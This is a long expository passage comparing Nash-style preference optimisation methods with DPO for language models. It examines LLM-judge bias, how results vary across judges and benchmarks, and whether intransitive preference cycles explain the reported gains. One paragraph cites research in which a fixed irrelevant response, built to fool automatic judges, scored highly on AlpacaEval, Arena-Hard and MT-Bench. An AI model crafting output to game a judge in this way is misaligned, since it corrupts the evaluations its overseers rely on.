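Human labels provide a more direct check. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. They measured how often GPT-4 chose that answer when people preferred the other, and how often it made the opposite mistake. The first error rate was 17.8 points higher. Correcting GPT-4's verdicts with held-out examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

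A judge can also be badly wrong without any such relationship. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that giving the same irrelevant response to every question could reach an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, twice INPO's best score. That response also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers designed it to fool the judge, so the result isn't evidence that DPO or Nash-style policies do so too. But a high score on these benchmarks is not enough to show that the answers are good.

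### When does a shared taste change the ranking?

A taste that the oracle and judge share does not automatically favour the Nash-style method, because the DPO baseline usually trains with the same oracle. Suppose training improves a policy's real quality by q points and its fit to the oracle's peculiar tastes by t points. Let s be the share of those tastes that the judge has too. If the effects simply add up, the lead of method A over method B is

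$$\text{lead} = (q_A - q_B) + s\,(t_A - t_B)$$

If both methods have learned the oracle's tastes equally well, the second term is zero because those tastes raise both scores by the same amount. If A has learned more of them, its margin over B increases with s. Suppose A gained 6 points from quality and 8 from taste, while B gained 8 from quality and 3 from taste. A leads by 3 points when the oracle is the judge (s = 1) but trails by 2 when the judge is independent (s = 0).

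Several differences already described, such as weaker regularisation or gold responses in the oracle's own style, could make t unequal. A baseline with a different oracle, such as the self-rewarding model in the DNO paper, gets no benefit from the shared taste.

### Iterative IPO under two judges

In the SPPO experiments, the ranking of the methods changed with the judge. Wu and colleagues had PairRM, the preference oracle used to train all three methods, compare the policies after the third round. IPO came first, SPPO second and DPO third. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the LC win rates were 28.5% for SPPO, 22.3% for DPO and 20.1% for IPO.

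PairRM's preference for long answers may have helped IPO, but AlpacaEval's length adjustment did not cause IPO's fall to last place, because IPO's raw win rate (22.5%) was also below DPO's (23.4%). IPO evidently learned something that PairRM rewarded but GPT-4 Turbo did not.

DPO shows a milder form of the same problem. PairRM ranked the third-round DPO policy above the second-round one, but GPT-4 Turbo scored the third-round policy lower, both with and without length control.

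SPPO beat this DPO baseline under both judges, so its lead is not specific to PairRM. IPO's lead over DPO disappeared when the judge changed, even though repeated IPO on fresh samples is also a Nash-style method. Winning the game defined by the oracle's preferences therefore did not guarantee a better result with another judge.

### INPO under three judges

A later paper compared INPO and DPO under three judges. It also introduced Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), which extends INPO's loss to several opponents, such as the policies from earlier rounds. Training started from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and used a Llama-based reward model as the oracle. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs.

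| Policy | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 48.3 | 43.9 | 54.0 |
| INPO | 49.3 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
| MNPO | 54.1 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| *INPO's lead over DPO* | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| *MNPO's lead over INPO* | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

All three judges rank the policies in the same order, but the gaps between them depend on the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo, INPO is barely better than DPO, and MNPO is far ahead of both. With GPT-4.1, INPO already achieves most of MNPO's improvement over DPO.

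Under GPT-4 Turbo, the standard deviations are about one point, so INPO's 1.0-point lead could be noise. Under GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, they are mostly below 0.2. Scores from separate training runs are rarely that close, so the three runs were probably repeated evaluations of the same policies. If so, the standard deviations measure how consistent each judge is, but not how much results would vary between training runs.

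The experiment does not settle whether INPO beats iterative DPO, because the DPO baseline was apparently offline and INPO also had the benefit of fresh responses. Even with that advantage, INPO's lead under GPT-4 Turbo was much smaller than the 14.1 and 6.4 points in the original paper. A faulty reproduction of INPO is unlikely to explain the smaller lead, because the MNPO team's INPO run from Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.5, close to the original 41.8. Gemma-2-9B-it may have had less to gain, since it scored 47.8% before this training.

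In the three-run comparison with XPO, the exploratory form of online DPO, INPO also led under both judges, by 5.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.6 with GPT-4o mini. But all four of these judges come from OpenAI, so a bias shared by OpenAI's models would affect all of these results. Online IPO's 61% win rate over online DPO was measured with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, but on summarization, a much narrower task.

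### Replacing the annotator in the DNO re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues changed the oracle but kept GPT-4o as the judge. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o in rating the 8B Llama policy's training responses. The opponent named in each column heading is the model whose answers the policy had to beat.

| Llama 8B policy | LC, GPT-4o | Raw, GPT-4o | LC, GPT-4-0613 | Raw, GPT-4-0613 |
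|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as annotator | 40.1 | 47.5 | 58.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o as annotator | 45.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the gain in LC win rate against GPT-4o fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. GPT-4o may rate responses more accurately than Llama 3.1 70B, which would make its labels better training data. Or training on GPT-4o's labels may have fitted the policy to GPT-4o's preferences, which would raise its score because GPT-4o was also the judge. These results can't separate the two explanations, because both predict a higher score for the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels and no other model served as judge. Tsai and colleagues also have no record of which model wrote the gold responses in the Llama-annotated run, so those responses may have changed along with the ratings.

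Before length control, the two trained policies' win rates against GPT-4o differ by only 0.8 points, so most of the 5.2-point gap comes from the length-control regression. This seems to leave little for either explanation to account for. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers, averaging 3,786 characters against 3,185, yet received a smaller deduction for length, possibly because a few extremely long answers are hard to adjust for.

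Li and colleagues found low leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which is weak evidence against the shared-taste explanation. If GPT-4o rates the style of Llama's students about as highly as that of its own, labels from a Llama model should not put a policy at much of a disadvantage. By the same reasoning, the remaining 8.4-point gain may still come partly from preferences that GPT-4o and Llama share.

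The swap mattered less with Mistral. The gain against GPT-4o was 9.5 points with Mistral Large as the annotator and 11.7 with GPT-4o as the annotator. The two policies were nearly equal against GPT-4-0613, at 38.7% and 38.2%.

An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations without new training by having a second judge, such as Gemini, judge the saved answers of both Llama policies. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels should keep its lead if those labels were simply more accurate, but the lead should shrink if it came from GPT-4o's particular preferences.

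### What can tests with checkable answers show?

Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions can be scored without relying on a judge's preferences. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones. But preference training mostly aims to improve open-ended answers, which many of these tests do not measure. Several multiple-choice tests are scored only by comparing the probabilities that the policy assigns to fixed options, so the policy does not write an answer. Equal scores on such tests do not rule out a real improvement in conversation. Falling scores are more informative, because they suggest that training has damaged other abilities.

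The next table gives average accuracy in percent. The tests differ between experiments, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Experiment and tests | Before training | DPO | SPPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO paper, Mistral, six tests | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.4 | – | – |
| INPO paper, SFT model, six tests | 55.5 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.0 | – |
| INPO paper, Instruct model, six tests | 57.8 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.9 | – |
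| MNPO paper, Gemma, seven general tests | 70.3 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| MNPO paper, Gemma, four tests of mathematics and code | 46.6 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 48.1 |

(The MNPO paper gives SPPO's average on the general tests as 70.2, but its seven individual scores average 70.5.)

The differences between DPO and the Nash-style methods are at most two points, and DPO beats both SPPO and INPO on the general tests with Gemma. Starting from the Instruct model, INPO raises the average by 0.1 points and the LC win rate on AlpacaEval by 17 points, so the AlpacaEval gain does not reflect a general increase in knowledge or reasoning.

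MNPO's lead depends on very few questions. It solved one of the 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the other methods in the table solved none. That problem adds 0.8 points to its average on mathematics and code. Without AIME, SPPO would be slightly ahead. On the general tests, MNPO leads DPO by 0.4 points because it answered eight more of the 198 questions correctly on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

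The GSM8K test contains grade-school math problems. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words.

| Test | Experiment | Before training | DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SPPO paper, Mistral | 41.9 | 32.3 | 42.7 | – |
| GSM8K | INPO paper, SFT model | 73.4 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K | INPO paper, Instruct model | 76.4 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
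| GSM8K | MNPO paper, Gemma | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| IFEval | INPO paper, SFT model | 35.2 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| IFEval | INPO paper, Instruct model | 47.6 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| IFEval | MNPO paper, Gemma | 72.3 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 73.2 |

In the SPPO experiments, GSM8K accounts for almost all of the difference between SPPO and DPO. DPO lost 9.6 points on it over three rounds, mostly in the last one, while SPPO gained slightly. On the other five tests, their averages are 0.2 points apart. Snorkel's iterative DPO policy and the IPO policy also fell on GSM8K, to 36.8% and 37.5%. The test has about 1,300 problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain a gap of ten points.

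This pattern fits the argument that SPPO protects the probability of good answers, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between winner and loser. But SPPO and DPO scored within a point of each other on GSM8K in the three later experiments, and SPPO's 2.8-point lead in the 20-variant study of a 1.5B model was not statistically significant. The damage in the SPPO experiments may therefore come from the particular DPO recipe used there. Some of it may not be a loss of mathematical ability, because the scoring software can miss the final answer in a written solution if the format has changed.

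Of the tests that don't use a judge, IFEval comes closest to what users want from a chat model and supports Nash-style methods most consistently. SPPO and INPO both scored above DPO in all three experiments, by 0.2 to 4.3 points. But with about 540 prompts, even the largest of these leads could be due to chance, and the two methods' leads aren't independent because they share a DPO baseline in each experiment. Starting from the Instruct model, all three methods also lowered the IFEval score, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

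The tests can also reveal losses that chat benchmarks miss. SPPO raised the LC win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 15.9 points, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.9%. The average over six tests still rose from 68.4 to 70.3, though more than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

### Has anyone asked people?

None of the papers behind these comparisons reports having people choose between a Nash-style policy's answers and a DPO policy's. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the benchmark for quality but use GPT-4 because it is easier to scale and reproduce. Tsai and colleagues list the lack of a human study as a limitation. *RLHF Workflow* reports human checks of answers from its iterative DPO policies but has no Nash-style policy to compare them with.

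The study would not have to be large. If people preferred INPO's answers to those of a well-tuned iterative DPO policy 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they preferred them 61% of the time, which is the size of online IPO's lead on summaries, about 160 comparisons would be enough. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so one human verdict on each pair of saved answers would cover either case. People also favour longer and formatted answers to some extent, so the study would still have to record length and formatting.

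## Do the gains depend on preferences that form cycles?

Most of the gains do not depend on cyclic preferences, as far as the published experiments show. Munos and colleagues proposed the game partly because a single score cannot represent such preferences. But INPO kept about two thirds of its AlpacaEval lead over iterative DPO when the training pairs were labelled by a reward model, whose labels cannot form cycles. Iterative DPO can also respond to a cycle if it trains on fresh samples labelled by a pairwise oracle.

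### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. If the training data cover all pairs evenly, the average win rates are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, counting a response against itself as half a win.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these data gives A a score of 0.42, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.42. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit always reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. But it can get the win rates for individual pairs wrong. Here, the scores imply that A beats C 60% of the time, but A loses to C 60% of the time. A policy that maximises the reward always answers A, and an opponent that always answers C beats it.

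The Nash policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, measured as the winner's win rate minus 50%. A's margin over B is 40 points and the other two margins are 10 points, so C is four times as likely as A or B. Each response then wins half its comparisons against the mixture. For example, A's win rate is 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5.

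The next table shows the probability of A over three rounds of training. The policy starts with equal probabilities, β is 0.1, and the reference resets every round. The calculation assumes that updates are exact and that labels are drawn with the oracle's probabilities. "Game update" means the multiplicative-weights step that DNO and SPPO are based on.

| Oracle | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
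|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Game update | 67% | 63% | 40% |
| Pairwise | Iterative DPO | 98% | 53% | 2% |
| Fixed reward model | Game update | 67% | 87% | 95% |
| Fixed reward model | Iterative DPO | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

With the pairwise oracle, both methods first shift the policy towards A and then towards C. Once the policy mostly answers A, most new comparisons involve A, and C wins 60% of its comparisons with A. Iterative DPO responds to these wins because its loss in effect fits a new Bradley–Terry model to each round's comparisons. With the fixed reward model, A remains likely to beat C in every round, so neither method can respond to the cycle. Developers could avoid this by refitting the reward model on new human comparisons each round, but it stayed fixed in the INPO experiments.

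None of the four runs settles at the Nash policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this behaviour for iterative IPO with three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. Let c be the current policy's weight in the reference, with the rest on a fixed uniform policy. With fully on-policy sampling, the policy keeps oscillating around the equilibrium if

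$$c^2 + \frac{a^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

If the reference resets fully every round, c is 1 and any cycle prevents exact updates from converging. INPO's experiments used a weight of 2/3 and a β of 0.005, so a cycle of 50.7% preferences would be enough to prevent convergence. Chen, He and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. They find that combining stronger anchoring to a fixed reference with smaller steps restores convergence. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also notes that online IPO's last policy circles the equilibrium, whereas Nash-MD's converges. The Nash-style methods with the best benchmark scores therefore do not reliably reach the Nash policy when preferences are cyclic.

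### When do the game and reward maximisation agree?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the game and reward maximisation pick the same response as long as neither is regularised. KL regularisation makes the two solutions differ:

$$\pi_{\text{reward}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{game}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}$$

Here w(y) is the response's win rate against the game's own equilibrium policy. Unlike a reward score, which has no upper limit, a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the equilibrium policy mostly writes responses that score about 5. A response that scores 8 wins 95% of the time against it, and one that scores 10 wins 99%. Moving from 8 to 10 therefore adds 2 points under the reward objective but only 0.04 under the game's. This gives the policy less incentive to seek extreme scores, which may help when those scores are errors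 of the reward model.

Limits on what the policy can do have a similar effect, as in the earlier example, where the policy with the higher average score lost most of its comparisons.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. With even sampling, B has an average win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first even though A beats it. The Nash policy always answers A. A pairwise oracle could therefore give Nash-style methods an advantage even if cycles were rare. Using a reward model as the oracle removes both this advantage and the cycles.

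### INPO with a reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained the SFT version of Llama-3-8B with INPO and with iterative DPO, using a Bradley–Terry reward model as the oracle for both. The last row gives INPO's lead over iterative DPO in a similar experiment that used a pairwise preference model instead.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
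| INPO without KL, reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| INPO, reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| *INPO's lead, reward model* | 9.3 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| *INPO's lead, preference model* | 14.1 | 8.2 | 0.14 |

With the reward model, which cannot express cycles, INPO kept 66% of its lead on AlpacaEval, and its lead on Arena-Hard was larger than with the preference model. INPO with the reward model also beat SPPO with the preference model, which can express cycles, by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.5 on Arena-Hard.

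In the reward-model runs, both methods trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses and used only the order of the two, not their scores. The difference in results must therefore come from the loss, the reference policy or the settings. The anchor to the initial policy accounts for 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on Arena-Hard, which leaves 7.1 and 9.4 points for the squared loss, the moving reference and the tuning. Tuning could explain a large part of this remainder, because Zhang and colleagues searched over β for INPO and apparently used the standard value for DPO.

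Other experiments also produced gains without cycles. In the three-run trial by Nan and colleagues, a reward model labelled the pairs, and INPO still led XPO by about five points. The MNPO experiments also used a reward model, and DNO's annotator gave each response a single score. None of these results can be evidence that Nash-style methods handle intransitive preferences better.

### What does a pairwise oracle add?

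Replacing the reward model with a preference model raised INPO's AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by only 0.2. This gap could be evidence for the game-theoretic approach, since we would expect it if the preference model contained information that only a Nash-style method could use.

On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the same change added less for INPO (3.1 points) than for iterative DPO (5.4 points). Chance could explain both patterns, because each comparison combines four single runs. If a run's LC win rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the trial by Nan and colleagues, the 4.8-point difference between the two AlpacaEval gains has a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

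The preference model may also be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that it scores higher than the reward model on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better of two responses. They take this as support for general preferences, but a more accurate model would help even if all preferences were transitive.

INPO also removes some of the cycles it encounters when it chooses pairs, because it drops a pair if the tournament's loser L beats the tournament's winner W. After the first comparisons, winners face only winners and losers face only losers, so L lost its first comparison to some response O. Unless O is W, O lost either to W or to another response that lost to W. If L then beats W, the preferences form a cycle, leaving ties aside, so the rule discards the pairs that reveal a cycle most directly. A cycle can still affect training, because different responses may win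 the tournaments as the policy changes.

A more direct test is to keep the training method fixed and change only the preference model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with SPPO using labels from two preference models, both built on Gemma-2B-it. One was a Bradley–Terry model, and the other was a general preference model, which represents each response as a vector and can express cycles. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with Bradley–Terry labels scored 40.9 and the other scored 42.1. This 1.2-point difference is well within the variation between single runs.

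Huang and colleagues got a higher score, 46.8, with a hybrid model that adds a cyclic term to an ordinary reward difference:

$$s(y,y') = \big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + v(y)^\top W\, v(y')$$

W is a matrix that reverses the sign of the second, cyclic term when the two responses are swapped. The run with the higher score also changed the training method, so its score alone doesn't show that cycles matter. In round t, the new method multiplies the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, which gives the cyclic term a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. On AlpacaEval, this schedule beat constant full weight by 1.75 points, so the best result came from using the cyclic term less. The larger weight on the reward difference also makes the labels more decisive, which could itself explain the improvement.

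In a further experiment with a 9B Gemma policy, the LC win rate was 38.4% before training, 48.8% after SPPO with Bradley–Terry labels and 52.2% with the hybrid model and its schedule. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without modelling cycles. The remaining quarter may not come from cycles either. Huang and colleagues found that the vectors in their cyclic term do not average to zero, although the theory requires it, so the term probably carries some ordinary ranking information.

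### How often do the preferences of LLM judges form cycles?

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this on AlpacaEval's prompts. For each prompt, a judge compared three models' answers in pairs. Xu and colleagues averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers to reduce position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

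They report two measures. One is the percentage of prompts on which the three verdicts violate transitivity. The other, *soft non-transitivity deviation*, measures how far each win rate is from the value that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two, and is zero when the predictions match exactly. In the example of A, B and C, the model predicts from the results involving C that A beats B 31% of the time, but the actual rate is 90%.

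| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo: violations | GPT-4 Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: violations | GPT-3.5 Turbo: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different in strength | 4.0% | 0.11 | 21.4% | 0.27 |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 0.13 | 22.5% | 0.26 |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 0.12 | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.14 | 20.9% | 0.26 |

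Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo is not far from random on this measure. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts are much more consistent, but violations become more common when the models being compared are close in strength. Violations may therefore also be common in training, where the oracle compares responses from a single policy. Eight responses contain 56 groups of three, so a violation rate of 8% would mean four or five intransitive groups per prompt.

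Averaging over prompts largely removes the violations. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with each other and found no cycle among their overall win rates, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, yet it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which model was the fixed opponent. A narrow lead on AlpacaEval may therefore depend on the choice of GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, even without a cycle.

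### Are cycles likely in theory?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They first prove that, if there are no exact ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then assume that each of m labellers, with m at least 3, ranks n responses at random. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

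$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one as the number of responses grows. With only three responses, cycles are less common. Liu, Long and colleagues drew random population shares for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

If all rankings are equally likely, no response is better than any other. Liu, Long and colleagues therefore extend the result to a model in which each response has a positive weight λ, and better responses have larger weights and tend to rank higher. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights must stay bounded as n grows. A labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. The preferences of an unlimited population would therefore contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from the majority votes of a limited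 number of labellers, which can differ from the population's preferences by chance.

The theorem is thus a good reason to expect cycles in a small panel's votes, but a weak reason to expect them in a large population's preferences. A large population can still have cyclic preferences if it contains groups with different tastes, as in Munos and colleagues' three-group example. How often this happens is an empirical question.

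A cycle also doesn't necessarily change the best policy. In an example by Liu, Long and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The Nash policy always gives the fourth response. That response has the highest average win rate when responses are sampled evenly, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would also rank it first. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the unregularised Nash policy mixes several responses only if no response beats all the others. Under their random-ranking assumptions, a response that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of responses grows, but those assumptions also limit how much better one response can be than another.

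### Real preferences or judge error?

Following a cycle may produce a policy that serves more people if the cycle reflects real disagreement among them, but if the cycle comes from the oracle's mistakes, the policy is trained on those mistakes. In the example of A, B and C, suppose people prefer A to C 60% of the time and the oracle has this pair backwards. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the pair correctly by averaging over the other comparisons, while the pairwise oracle leads both iterative DPO and the game update towards the worse response.

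Much of the evidence suggests that the cycles come from error. Xu and colleagues found more violations on prompts where the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this happened on over 96% of prompts. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined the choices 20 models made between Quora items and found fewer cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67), though the trend was weaker after excluding models with strong position bias. Because the models were choosing between items rather than judging answers, this is only indirect evidence about oracles.

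Position bias does not explain every cycle, because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes formed cycles even when its verdicts did not depend on the order of the responses. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of violations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a possible reason. A model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own, so that its combined choices form a cycle. For an oracle, the rankings might correspond to different criteria, such as accuracy and brevity.

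Chen, He and colleagues built cycles of this kind from human ratings. They took sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset, which rates each response on several qualities, and compared each pair on one quality chosen at random. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic sets and 4,924 sets with a consistent order, where preferences were also stronger between responses further apart in the ranking. The proportion of cyclic sets depends on the random choice of qualities and on the filtering, so it is not an estimate of how often people's overall preferences form cycles.

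Removing cycles from an evaluator's training data tests whether they carry useful information. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had Qwen2.5-Max compare several models' answers to each question. They report that 68% of the answers belonged to an intransitive group, meaning that a chain of wins and ties led from the answer back to itself. One inconsistent verdict can place a whole ranking in such a group, so this figure is not comparable with the rates that Xu and colleagues report. Yu and colleagues then discarded the verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ranking, about a fifth of the data, and trained a smaller evaluator on the rest. Its agreement with people was 0.6 points higher than after training on all the data. If the discarded verdicts had mostly reflected human preferences, agreement should have fallen. But the change is small, and the people's verdicts may have been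 too few or too noisy to reveal a real cycle.

Nobody has tested INPO and iterative DPO with two oracles that differ only in whether they can express cycles. Researchers could build such a pair by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to the verdicts of INPO's preference model on fresh responses each round. They would have to check that the two oracles agree with people about equally often on ordinary pairs, so that a difference in accuracy doesn't confound the test. If INPO's extra five points on AlpacaEval disappeared with the fitted reward model across several training runs, they probably came from information that a single score cannot represent. Researchers could then collect human verdicts on the groups of responses where the preference model's verdicts form cycles, to see whether that information reflects what people want.
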